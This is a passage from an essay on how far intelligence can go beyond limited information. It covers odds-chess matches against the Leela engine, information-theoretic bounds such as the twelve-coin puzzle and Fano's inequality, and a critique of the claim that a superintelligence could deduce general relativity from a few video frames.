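Hikaru Nakamura's results come from two of Kaufman's posts, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). Kaufman described Nakamura in early 2025 as second in the live world rankings. The project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the other rook-odds scores. Kaufman's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers games in which Leela started without its queen and the opponent started without a knight. Restrepo's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025) quotes Kaufman on a match at full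 queen odds.

| Handicap | Opponent | Time | Trained engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Players in the world top 50 | 3+2 | 96% of 80 games |
| Knight | Nakamura | 3+2 | 14 of 16 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3+2 | 9.5 of 14 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3+2 | 44.5 of 59 |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 90+30 | 22 of 31 |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3+1 | 14 of 34 |
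| Queen | Jaan Ehlvest | 3+0 | 3 of 4 |

Ehlvest was once ranked fifth in the world, but he was 63 when he played these four games, and he thought he lost mainly because he moved faster than he needed to. Xiong, who has a blitz rating above 2700, was the only player with a winning score in the queen-for-knight challenge at 3+1. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games in that challenge, and the engine had no network trained for that handicap.

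Most of these games were very fast, and extra time helps the person more than the engine. Kaufman reports that Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old grandmaster rated 2473, led the classical match at knight odds by 4 to 3 with one game left. Each player had an hour plus 30 seconds per move. The Jerusalem report estimates, from blitz and classical results at rook odds, that the slower games raised human play by about 600 Elo points. It also estimates that a person would need a rating of about 2400 to be evenly matched with the engine in classical games at rook odds, and about 2600 at knight odds.

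titotal's general conclusion survives these results. Some handicaps are too large for any player, as the lone king proves, and Xiong found one that he could exploit even at blitz speed. But the necessary advantage is much larger than the experiment suggested. titotal wrote, "All I need is an extra queen." Against the trained engine, the Jerusalem report says, a person needs to be close to international-master strength just to break even at queen odds in blitz. titotal's rating was more than 1,000 points lower. Part of this difference may be due to the clock, since titotal mentions no time limit for the human side, so the results don't establish how a player of that strength would do against the trained engine in a slow game.

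The effect of a few extra minutes supports Hoel's view that things other than intelligence can decide a contest. But he also thinks that intelligence often matters less as strategy games get more complex, and the opposite happened within chess. titotal won by simplifying the position. Leela avoids exchanges and keeps the position complicated until the human player overlooks something, and in Jerusalem nobody beat it at rook odds with a Lichess accuracy score below 97%. Hoel's reason was that complex games bring noise and hidden information, which chess doesn't have, so he could still be right about war or politics.

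Chess players knew the complete rules and still misjudged what was possible. According to the Jerusalem report, it seemed obvious for decades that a master with an extra rook would beat any machine in a classical game. In the games it covers, the engine won 9, drew 5 and lost 3 against titled players, using only moves that everyone knew were legal. If people can misjudge the limits of play this badly in a game with known rules, their estimates of the limits in a richer domain deserve less trust, whether high or low.

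### What a claim of boundedness needs

A claim that no agent can do better than a certain result requires a closed system, where nothing outside the description can affect the outcome. Even organised chess isn't closed, because events outside the rules of chess can decide a game. titotal guessed that the realistic way to beat Stockfish on equal terms would be to stumble on a bug in its code. In Jerusalem, a computer crash gave one player a draw in a position he would probably have lost. Another player entered the wrong move just as he was about to force a draw, and the organisers gave him the draw anyway.

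Someone must also enforce the rules. A player who secretly consults a second engine can play better moves than he would find himself, so Kaufman refused to pay the prize in his online challenge to anyone suspected of engine help. If a player could deceive or bribe the organiser, the option set would have to include those actions, and a limit derived from the legal moves alone would no longer hold.

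The measure of outcomes has to include everything the agent might want. In the queen-for-knight challenge, players found it fairly easy to draw, because Leela usually allowed a repetition of moves when it was far behind. But the $300 prize required a winning score over 30 games, so a player who wanted the money had to avoid draws that would have satisfied someone who just wanted to avoid losing. Likewise, if the burglar's safe also holds private letters, the owner might pay far more than $2,000 to get them back.

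Physics sets some bounds of this kind on real machines, and we can work them out without listing every possible design. A heat engine that runs between a source at 600 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of the heat it absorbs into work, whatever its design. That limit applies only to the work obtained from each unit of heat at those two temperatures. An engineer who wants more electricity can burn more fuel, find a hotter source, or build a wind turbine.

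## How much one observation can tell

An observation with $k$ distinguishable results gives on average at most $\log_2 k$ bits about anything, whoever makes it and however they reason about it afterwards. This limit from information theory is as general as the limit on heat engines, which covers every possible design.

To derive the limit, let $X$ be what a reasoner wants to know and $Y$ the observation. The uncertainty about the pair is the uncertainty about either one, plus whatever uncertainty about the other remains once we know the first:

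$$H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y \mid X) = H(Y) + H(X \mid Y).$$

Rearranging gives two expressions for the mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

The last term, $H(Y \mid X)$, is the uncertainty about the observation that remains once $X$ is known. It can't be negative, so $I(X;Y) \le H(Y)$. A quantity with $k$ possible values has an entropy of at most $\log_2 k$ bits, which it reaches when the values are equally likely.

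For many observations this limit is too high to matter. A million-pixel photograph with 256 possible shades per pixel can carry up to 8 million bits, but the burglar may learn nothing about the code from a photograph of the safe's closed door. The limit matters most when an observation has few possible results.

### Twelve coins and three weighings

In a well-known puzzle, one of twelve identical-looking coins is counterfeit and is slightly heavier or lighter than the rest. The solver has three weighings on a two-pan balance to find the counterfeit and determine whether it is heavy or light.

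The odd coin could be any of the twelve and either heavy or light, so there are 24 possibilities, or 4.58 bits of uncertainty if they are equally likely. A weighing has three possible results (left pan down, right pan down, or balance) and gives at most $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. Two weighings have only nine combinations of results, which is too few. Three have 27, or up to 4.75 bits, so the limit allows a solution in three weighings.

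One solution begins by weighing coins 1–4 against coins 5–8:

- **The pans balance.** The counterfeit is among coins 9–12. The solver weighs 9, 10 and 11 against three genuine coins. If the pans balance again, 12 is the counterfeit, and weighing it against a genuine coin shows whether it is heavy or light. If they tip, the direction shows whether the counterfeit is heavy or light, and weighing 9 against 10 identifies it.
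- **Coins 1–4 go down.** One of them is heavy, or one of 5–8 is light. The solver weighs 1, 2 and 5 against 3, 4 and 6. If the left pan goes down, 1 or 2 is heavy or 6 is light, and weighing 1 against 2 settles which. If the right pan goes down, 3 or 4 is heavy or 5 is light, and weighing 3 against 4 settles it. If the pans balance, the lighter of 7 and 8 is the counterfeit.
- **Coins 5–8 go down.** The same method works with the two groups swapped.

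After the first weighing, the solver can distinguish at most nine possibilities with the two weighings left. The table shows why the number of coins on the balance matters.

| First weighing | Possibilities left if the pans tip | Possibilities left if they balance | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 6 | 12 | 1.50 bits |
| 4 against 4 | 8 | 8 | 1.58 bits |
| 5 against 5 | 10 | 4 | 1.48 bits |
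| 6 against 6 | 12 | cannot happen | 1.00 bit |

Starting by weighing three coins against three makes the puzzle unsolvable, because it can leave twelve possibilities. Yet that weighing gives only 0.08 bits less information than the best one.

With thirteen coins there are 26 possibilities, still fewer than 27, yet no method always works. Nguyen (2015) proves this in *Optimal non-adaptive solutions for the counterfeit coin problem* by looking at the first weighing. If each pan holds five or more coins and the pans tip, at least ten possibilities remain. If each pan holds four or fewer and they balance, at least five coins remain suspect, which again leaves at least ten possibilities. Nguyen assumes that the counterfeit differs so little in weight that the fuller pan always goes down, so putting more coins in one pan than the other doesn't help.

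A spare coin known to be genuine makes the thirteen-coin puzzle solvable, because the solver can weigh five suspects against four suspects and the spare. This leaves nine possibilities if the pans tip and eight if they balance. The spare allows a better experiment even though it carries no information about which coin is counterfeit.

Without the spare, the solver can still handle thirteen coins if they only have to find the counterfeit, not determine whether it is heavy or light. Fourteen coins are too many, although picking one out of fourteen takes only 3.81 bits. Whenever the counterfeit is on the balance, the results also reveal whether it is heavy or light, which uses some of the 4.75 bits on information the solver doesn't need. Counting results can therefore prove that a task is impossible, but can't show that a solution exists.

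### Bits of evidence

The limit of $\log_2 k$ is an average over all the results an observation might have. To judge one result after seeing it, we compare its probability under two hypotheses. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{result})}{P(B \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid A)}{P(\text{result} \mid B)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of *bits of evidence* that the result gives for $A$ over $B$. Each bit doubles the odds. When several results are independent under each hypothesis, their bits add.

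In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky illustrates this with a lottery that draws six balls from seventy. There are 131,115,985 possible tickets, and a player has some black boxes that test them. Each box always beeps for the winning ticket and beeps for a losing one with probability 1/4, independently of the other boxes. A beep therefore gives 2 bits of evidence that the ticket is the winner.

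| Boxes that beep | Bits of evidence | Odds that the ticket wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no test) | 0 | 1 to 131,115,984 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 to 125 |
| 14 | 28 | about 2 to 1 |
| 17 | 34 | about 131 to 1 |

A losing ticket has less than a one-in-a-million chance of making ten boxes beep, but there are so many losing tickets that about 125 of them would do so. A player who stops at the first ticket that makes ten boxes beep has therefore probably picked a losing one.

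The odds in the table are for a ticket chosen before testing, which has a 67% chance of being the winner if it passes all 14 boxes. If the player instead runs all 131 million tickets through the boxes and buys one that passes every test, she wins about 79% of the time. On average, 0.49 losing tickets pass. Usually none do, so the only ticket left is the winner. When several losing tickets pass, she still makes only one losing purchase at most.

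### Surprise, evidence and averages

Yudkowsky's essay also uses bits to measure surprise, so that a result with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits. Some readers correctly objected that this is a different quantity from bits of evidence. If a hypothesis has a probability of 1/1024, learning for certain that it is true carries 10 bits of surprise. But 10 bits of evidence only raise its odds from 1:1023 to about even, and no finite number of bits of evidence can make it certain.

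A surprising result may also provide no evidence. Any particular sequence of ten fair coin flips has a probability of 1/1024, so it carries 10 bits of surprise. But it gives the burglar zero bits of evidence about the safe's code, because the sequence is equally likely whatever the code is.

The average information from an observation can be much less than the information from its most surprising result. Suppose an alarm has a 1 in 1024 chance of sounding on any given day. If it sounds, that gives 10 bits of information, while a silent day gives only 0.0014 bits. The average, weighted by probability, is about 0.011 bits. Even if the alarm is never wrong, checking it once a day gives at most about 0.011 bits per check, on average, about whatever it detects.

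In the lottery, a beep is 2 bits of evidence for the ticket in the box. But testing one random ticket in one box gives on average only about 0.000000015 bits about which ticket will win, because the ticket is almost certainly a loser whether or not the box beeps. A player who could ask whether the winning ticket is in the first half of a numbered list would get almost exactly 1 bit, and could identify the ticket with 27 questions that each halve the remaining list.

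### How strong a single observation can be

A single observation can still be very strong evidence. In *Strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. He puts the prior odds that a person has that name at 1 to 1,000,000, and guesses that the listener would afterwards accept a bet at 20 to 1 that it is on his driving licence. The likelihood ratio is then 20,000,000 to 1, or about 24 bits. This is consistent with the limit on average information, because he could have given any of a huge number of names.

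Strong evidence for a false hypothesis has to be rare. If $B$ is true, the chance of a result that favours $A$ over $B$ by $b$ bits or more is at most $2^{-b}$, because every such result is at least $2^b$ times as probable under $A$ as under $B$, and the probabilities under $A$ can't add up to more than 1. For 24 bits, the chance is at most about 1 in 17 million.

That guarantee depends on having the likelihoods right, and several people who discussed Mark Xu's essay doubted that he did. One of them, Marcello Herreshoff, imagines that one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence in a random victim's name. Looking at a licence can't make anyone more than 99.9% sure of a person's identity in that case. For a one-in-a-million name, the licence still provides almost 30 bits of evidence, but examining it again adds nothing, because a thief's licence would look the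 same. Herreshoff concludes that it is often easy to find enough evidence to make an unlikely hypothesis worth considering, but much harder to find enough to make it nearly certain.

Another commenter says he would be suspicious if someone introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister. People are more likely to use a famous name falsely, so someone's statement of his own name is weaker evidence when the name is famous.

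### What thinking about data can add

Once a reasoner has an observation, it can analyse it for as long as it likes. The data processing inequality limits what this can achieve. If a reasoner works out a conclusion $Z$ from an observation $Y$, and $Z$ depends on the world only through $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

Someone who has both $Y$ and $Z$ knows no more about $X$ than someone who has only $Y$, because $Z$ adds at most some randomness unrelated to $X$. But they know at least as much as someone who has only $Z$. So $Z$ can't carry more information about $X$ than $Y$ does.

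The obvious objection is that people learn a great deal by thinking. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without further observations, and the program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at board games without any human games, starting from simple rules and a short learning algorithm. In Shannon's theory, however, a fixed calculation from known inputs has only one possible result, so the result has zero entropy and carries no information. Finzi and colleagues think it would clearly be wrong to say that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

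They resolve the conflict by limiting the observer's computation. Shannon's measures describe an observer with unlimited computation, who knows the best move in every chess position from the rules alone. A person or a real machine has to calculate the move, and so learns something from the result.

An observer with limited computation may even find useful patterns that aren't stated in a system's rules. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. A reasoner with unlimited computation could simulate every cell. Finzi and colleagues point out that an observer who can't do this can learn which kinds of objects appear on the grid and how they move. They propose a measure, *epiplexity*, of how much structure an observer with limited computation can extract from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer.

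None of this contradicts the data processing inequality, because computation can make the information in a learner's inputs easier to use but cannot add to it. Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information depends on which prediction rules an agent can use. In their example of recognising what a picture shows, the pixels already contain all the information about this that any analysis of them could yield, but a simple prediction rule does much better after a program has converted them into suitable features. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies the same measure to datasets and also notes that a good feature makes existing information easier to use without creating any. The same limit appears in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026). The next section covers Solomonoff induction, the idealised method of prediction named in that title.

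Reasoning alone can settle a question only if the reasoner's inputs already determine the answer. The rules of chess determine whether a position is winning, so AlphaZero could discover this by playing against itself. But a program needs evidence about a particular opponent to learn which opening they will choose tomorrow, because the rules don't determine that choice.

### From missing bits to mistakes

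*Fano's inequality* converts a shortage of information into a minimum rate of error. Suppose a reasoner uses an observation $Y$ to guess which of $M$ hypotheses is true, and is wrong with probability $P_e$. Then

$$H(X \mid Y) \le H_2(P_e) + P_e \log_2(M-1),$$

where $H_2(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability $p$.

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the right-hand side of Fano's inequality as two steps towards finding the truth after a guess. The first step is to learn whether the guess is correct, which involves $H_2(P_e)$ bits of uncertainty. If it is wrong, which happens with probability $P_e$, the second step is to find the truth among the remaining $M-1$ hypotheses, which involves at most $\log_2(M-1)$ bits.

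If all $M$ hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, a simpler and slightly weaker version is

$$P_e \ge 1 - \frac{I(X;Y) + 1}{\log_2 M}.$$

The error rate is at least the uncertainty that remains after the observation, minus one bit, divided by the original uncertainty.

For the four-digit safe, a glimpse of the last digit carries 3.32 of the 13.29 bits, so the simpler version puts the burglar's error rate at no less than 67%. His actual error rate on the first try is 99.9%. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every observation that carries 3.32 bits, and some are much more useful to him than the last digit. Suppose a friend has a 25% chance of finding out the whole code and otherwise learns nothing. The friend's report also carries 3.32 bits on average, but with it the burglar opens the safe on his first try a quarter of the time.

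Counting the possible results gives a tighter limit for the glimpse. An observation with $k$ possible results can lead to at most $k$ different guesses, so with $M$ equally likely hypotheses, the best guess is right with probability at most $k/M$. The last digit has ten possible values, so the limit is 10/10,000, or 1 in 1,000, which is exactly the burglar's chance of guessing right.

### Noise

Suppose a signal answers a yes-or-no question but is wrong 10% of the time. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the reasoner starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After receiving the signal, it still doesn't know whether the signal is wrong, which leaves $H_2(0.1)$, or 0.47 bits, of uncertainty. The signal therefore carries 0.53 bits of information. If one answer was more likely beforehand, the signal carries less.

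Fano's inequality gives the exact minimum error rate here. With two hypotheses and 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, the error rate must be at least 10%, and the reasoner achieves this by believing the signal. Further analysis of that signal cannot lower the rate.

Asking the same question again helps if the errors are independent, but much of the second reading repeats the first, so the two together carry 0.74 bits rather than the 1.06 obtained by adding them separately. Asking a different question makes better use of the second signal. Scarlett and Cevher show that if each signal's errors are independent of the others, the total information is at most the sum of what the signals carry separately, even when the reasoner chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

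This sets a minimum number of questions for identifying the winning lottery ticket. If every answer is correct, 27 yes-or-no questions are enough. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, Fano's inequality shows that identifying the ticket correctly 99% of the time takes at least 49.

Noise is much more expensive when the hypotheses make almost the same predictions. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 51% of the time. Each head gives $\log_2(0.51/0.50)$, or 0.0286 bits of evidence for the bias, and each tail gives 0.0291 bits against it. If the coin really is biased, the average evidence per flip is

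$$0.51 \times 0.02857 - 0.49 \times 0.02915 \approx 0.00029 \text{ bits}.$$

It takes about 35,000 flips to reach an expected 10 bits of evidence, or odds of about 1,000 to 1 from an even start. The evidence varies between sets of flips with a standard deviation of about 5.4 bits, so a biased coin will look more like a fair one about 3% of the time.

To detect a coin's bias, a genius needs to see as many flips as a clerk who keeps a tally, because the numbers of heads and tails contain all the evidence about the bias. Both would need about four times as many flips to detect a bias of 50.5% as to detect one of 51%.

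### Getting more from observations

Intelligence can help a great deal in choosing what to observe. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 blood samples is infected, and that a test can detect infection in a mixture of samples. Testing them one by one could take 999 tests. Testing a mixture of half the samples, then repeating this with whichever half contains the infected one, takes at most ten. No experimenter, however clever, can guarantee success with nine tests of this kind, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

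A better instrument can raise the limit by giving more distinguishable results. Suppose there are ten bags of coins, and every coin in one bag is a gram too light. With a scale that reads to the gram, one weighing is enough to identify the light bag. The solver takes one coin from the first bag, two from the second, and so on, and weighs them together. The number of missing grams is the number of the bag. A balance with two pans gives only three results per weighing, so it needs at least three weighings to distinguish ten bags.

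Extra digits on a scale's display add no information if they are only noise. When a measurement is already much more precise than the reasoner's prior knowledge, halving its typical error adds about 1 bit.

Combining sources also helps, but the gain depends on how they are related. In an online discussion of Mark Xu's essay, the data scientist Satvik Beri warns that people become overconfident when they add up many small pieces of evidence and ignore the correlations between them. His example is a trader who has an excellent year. The year's 250 or so trading days are far from 250 independent tests of skill, because markets can stay in one pattern for a long time. A strategy that suits the pattern may succeed all year and then do no better than average the next.

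Two sources can also give more information together than the sum of what each gives alone. Suppose the safe's owner writes a random digit on one note. She then adds that digit to the final digit of the code and writes the last digit of the sum on a second note. Either note alone gives the burglar no information about the code, because its digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 whatever the code is. With both notes, he can subtract the first digit from the second, adding 10 if the result is negative, and get the final digit of the code, which is 3.32 bits of information.

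## How much theory can be drawn from little data

A sufficiently intelligent observer might seem able to work out Newton's law of gravity from a moment of video, because the law fits on one line and a webcam produces millions of bits a second. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence reasoning by Bayes' rule would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newtonian mechanics higher. He added that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

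### The story's argument

Yudkowsky sets the story in a world where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to brighten and dim, one star each second, and each change gives one bit. The changes stop after about seven weeks, for a total of 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. People arrange the bits into a 256-by-512 grid with 32 bits in each cell. Two theories survive years of study. One treats the grid as a projection from a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules.

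Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space but none of the main automaton theories. The third grid shows how those movements speed up or slow down, and the physicists have to make major changes to their laws. The fifth grid looks almost exactly as they expect.

The people in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens who send the grids stand for us. Yudkowsky is answering people who say that finite data limits what anyone can deduce. He agrees that it does. Much as in the previous section, the limit is that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he argues that this limit may be far above anything people achieve. He compares it to a supernova, whose power is also limited but still too great for a fireproof suit to protect anyone.

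A reader of the story calculated how many more observations a less efficient reasoner needs. Suppose each observation lets one reasoner rule out half of the remaining hypotheses and another rule out only a quarter. To narrow a billion hypotheses to one, the first needs about 30 observations and the second about 72.

The story can't show that such feats are possible, because Yudkowsky decides what the aliens' world is like and whether his physicists guess correctly. But a real contest inspired by it gives him some support. The organiser published an unexplained file of numbers, which a short program had produced by applying simple arithmetic to a queue that began with three numbers. Participants reconstructed the program in two days. The organiser thought the puzzle was too easy, partly because the file recorded every step of the process. By contrast, a webcam records only a few effects of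 a much larger system.

### What the frames show

titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, examined the claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). titotal took it to mean that three frames would make Newton's law of gravity a leading hypothesis, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. That is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. titotal's reason for reading it this way was that writing down an equation is different from deducing it, since a monkey with a typewriter could write one down by chance.

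titotal accepts that the first few frames reveal a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near the middle of the red patch move further than marks near its edges. Some marks disappear at one edge and new ones appear at the other. An observer could infer that the patch is a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can show that the object's speed is changing.

Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers a millimetre. An apple released at the first frame falls 5.45 mm by the second frame and another 16.35 mm by the third. The difference between these distances, 10.9 mm, gives the acceleration. If the observer locates the apple to within half a pixel in each frame, the difference may be wrong by up to 2 mm, or about 18%.

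Measuring an acceleration from positions takes at least three frames. A summary quoted in LessWrong's rerun of the story therefore overstates the case when it suggests that one or two could reveal something like Galileo's law, that the distance an object falls grows as the square of the time. Even three frames can't test that law, because some constant acceleration fits any three positions exactly, so the first test comes with the fourth frame. Later frames add less and less, and titotal asks what frame 21 could reveal that the first 20 had not.

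An observer who has established that the apple accelerates steadily still doesn't know why. titotal lists several explanations that fit equally well:

- The camera is on a spaceship that is steadily speeding up.
- The ground exerts a constant force on everything.
- Objects have an unseen property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground.
- Objects naturally accelerate unless something stops them.

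Newton's explanation requires a body outside the picture that is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in view. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ newtons, which, with no other forces, would move each just over a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is ten times too small, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A video of two apples would therefore show them falling side by side without visibly approaching each other, which looks like evidence against attraction between masses. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls on it. Averaging over many videos might not help, because two apples close together also change the flow of air between them.

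The frames don't show how gravity changes with distance either. Under Newton's law, the apple's acceleration changes by about three parts in ten million over a metre of height. A constant force, or one that falls with the cube of distance, would produce the same pixels.

General relativity is even harder to detect. At the Earth's surface it changes Newton's prediction by roughly seven parts in ten billion. Over the 21.8 mm that the apple falls, the difference is about 0.015 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. The observer would have to double the precision of its measurements 26 times to detect it. Even then, it could explain the difference by assuming a slightly heavier planet, because it wouldn't know the Earth's mass.

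Astronomers distinguished general relativity from Newton's theory by observing much larger masses. Mercury's orbit was turning about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicted. Light that passes close to the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree. Astronomers needed special equipment and a solar eclipse to photograph this.

The blade of grass doesn't help much. titotal thinks an observer could model it as a thin sheet that bends under a downward force, but the video doesn't reveal its mass, its density, or the internal structure that keeps it upright.

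### Why data need a prior

Philosophers call it *underdetermination* when more than one theory fits the data. More observations can sometimes resolve it, as observations of Mercury's orbit did for Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity. But when two theories give the same probability to everything the observer has seen, their relative odds stay the same as in the prior.

titotal demonstrates the problem with the two pictures in the essay, an apple and a field of grass. Both are computer-generated, and the software behind them included neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. An observer who concluded from these pictures that general relativity produced them would have been wrong.

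If every possible sequence of bits were equally likely, no amount of data would help predict the next bit, because half of the sequences that begin with the same million bits continue with a 0 and half with a 1. The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, apply the same reasoning to search. Suppose a searcher wants the best of a finite set of options, and every way of assigning values to the options is equally likely. Then the searcher learns nothing about the untested options from the values it has already seen. All search methods that never test the same option twice perform equally well on average, so an intelligent searcher does no better than one that picks untested options at random.

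The theorems don't apply to most other priors. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that the theorems hold exactly when any two assignments that contain the same values in a different order are equally likely. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) calls this condition "block uniformity". A photograph and a random shuffle of its pixels contain the same values, so the theorems would hold for photographs only if cameras produced the shuffled picture as often as the original.

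If only the problems in some set can occur, and all are equally likely, the condition is that the set includes every rearrangement of each problem in it. Few sets meet this condition. With three options and two possible values, 15 of the 255 sets do, and with four options, only 31 of 65,535 do. Igel and Toussaint also argue in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that real-world problems are unlikely to meet the condition.

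The theorems therefore show that a reasoner can't learn without a prior that favours some possibilities over others, but they don't show which prior it should use.

### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that favours simple explanations and includes every hypothesis a computer can express. Yudkowsky uses this prior to define the limit on what anyone could extract from data.

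Imagine choosing a program by flipping a coin for each bit. A particular program of $\ell$ bits then has probability $2^{-\ell}$. The probability that Solomonoff gives to some data $x$ is the total for all programs whose output begins with $x$. In the notation of *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011),

$$M(x) = \sum_{U(p) = x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)},$$

where $U$ is a computer that can run any program, and the asterisk means that anything may follow $x$. The coding rules ensure that no valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. To predict the next bit, the reasoner discards every program that has produced a wrong bit and takes a weighted vote among the rest.

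Suppose two programs, of 100 and 110 bits, both reproduce the data so far. The shorter one has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one. If the shorter program later gets a single bit wrong, its weight falls to zero. If the hypotheses only assign probabilities to the data, the longer one needs 10 bits of evidence in its favour to reach equal weight.

This method learns quickly when the truth is simple. Suppose the data really come from a probability rule $\mu$, and the shortest program that computes it has $K$ bits. The mixture includes that program, so (with a suitable choice of coding) it gives every string at least $2^{-K}$ times the probability that $\mu$ does:

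$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K}\mu(x).$$

Taking logarithms, the reasoner's total surprise at the data is at most $K$ bits more than that of someone who knew $\mu$ from the start, however long the data run. Let $M_n$ and $\mu_n$ be the probabilities that the two give to bit $n$ being a 1. Then the expected total of the squared differences is also limited:

$$\sum_n E\left[(M_n - \mu_n)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K.$$

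*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* credits Solomonoff with the first bound on his predictor's expected total squared error. If the true rule takes a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, that total is at most about 2,770, so on average no more than about 11,000 predictions can ever be wrong by 0.5 or more. For comparison, one uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels has more than seven million bits.

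The bound applies to predictions, so it doesn't guarantee that the reasoner finds the true law. If constant acceleration and general relativity predict the same pixels, the reasoner can predict perfectly without deciding between them. Program lengths also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits. This matters little over a long run of data, but it could determine how the theories rank after three frames.

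The guarantee is also weaker when a pattern determines only part of the data. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, study sequences in which a computable pattern fixes some of the bits, as when every second bit repeats the one before. The total squared error on those bits is finite, but their bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern. For a pattern that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is too large to be useful, though actual learning might be much faster. They prove a polynomial bound for a more restricted kind of pattern.

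No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, because it requires the output of every program, and no general procedure can identify the programs that run forever without producing anything. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) notes that any predictor with the same guarantee is also uncomputable. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a program that always outputs whichever bit the predictor considers less likely. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, yet the predictor's probability for each bit is off by at least 0.5. Computers can only approximate Solomonoff's method, for example by running more and more programs for longer and longer.

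### The length of a theory

One of titotal's readers defended Yudkowsky using this prior. The reader guessed that general relativity or quantum field theory, the modern theory of particles and forces, would take less than a kilobyte of code. A few images contain megabytes of data, which seemed to the reader more than enough to identify either theory.

Another reader argued that general relativity may not be much more complicated than Newton's theory. Its central equation is short in the language of curved spaces, and it seems complicated partly because people find flat space natural. titotal replied that Newton's law still takes far fewer symbols, and that someone simulating an apple in a room would use neither theory, since a constant downward force gives the same picture. The reader objected that titotal was confusing a theory's length with its running time. Solomonoff's prior does ignore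 running time, but it counts the length of a program that outputs pixels, and that program must include a method for solving the equation as well as the equation itself.

The program must also describe much more than gravity. To reproduce the video, it has to specify a camera, where the camera points, how it turns light into numbers, and an apple of a certain shape and colour falling in front of it on a planet of a certain size. Hutter makes a similar point about theories of the whole universe in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009). They can describe ever larger worlds, but they predict nothing unless they also locate the observer. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) summarises his rule as minimising the length of the theory plus the length of the description that locates the observer in it.

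The first reader replied that a megabyte might be enough for these extra details. Some of them take fewer bits than one might expect. Picking out one cubic metre of the observable universe takes about 268 bits, and a tenth of a second from its history takes about 62 more. But this address is useful only if the program already generates a universe that contains this particular apple. A law of gravity doesn't do that, and the rest of the description could be very long.

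Even if a megabyte is enough, a theory becomes more likely only if it shortens the description of the data by more than its own length. It isn't enough for the data to take up more space than the theory. For example, "A red sphere accelerates downwards at 10.9 pixels per frame per frame" already describes the apple's motion. Replacing this with general relativity makes the program longer and predicts no additional pixels.

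### Light and shadow

Some of titotal's critics thought the light in the picture would reveal more physics than the apple's fall. Even in a single frame, shading shows the apple's shape and the direction of the light, and water droplets on its skin bend light in a regular way. An observer might work out the laws of electromagnetism from optics. Those laws led Einstein to special relativity, which he later extended to include gravity in general relativity. The colours of sunlight might also suggest quantum theory, since physicists first needed it to explain the light that hot objects give off.

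titotal answered that a webcam records only three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue. Many different spectra produce the same three numbers, and the observer doesn't know what temperature is or which frequencies the filters let through. titotal agreed that a spectrograph, which measures each frequency separately, would make some of this possible. The first steps towards relativity are also hard to take from video. Light crosses a metre in about three nanoseconds, ten million times less than the gap between frames, so nothing in view shows that its speed is finite.

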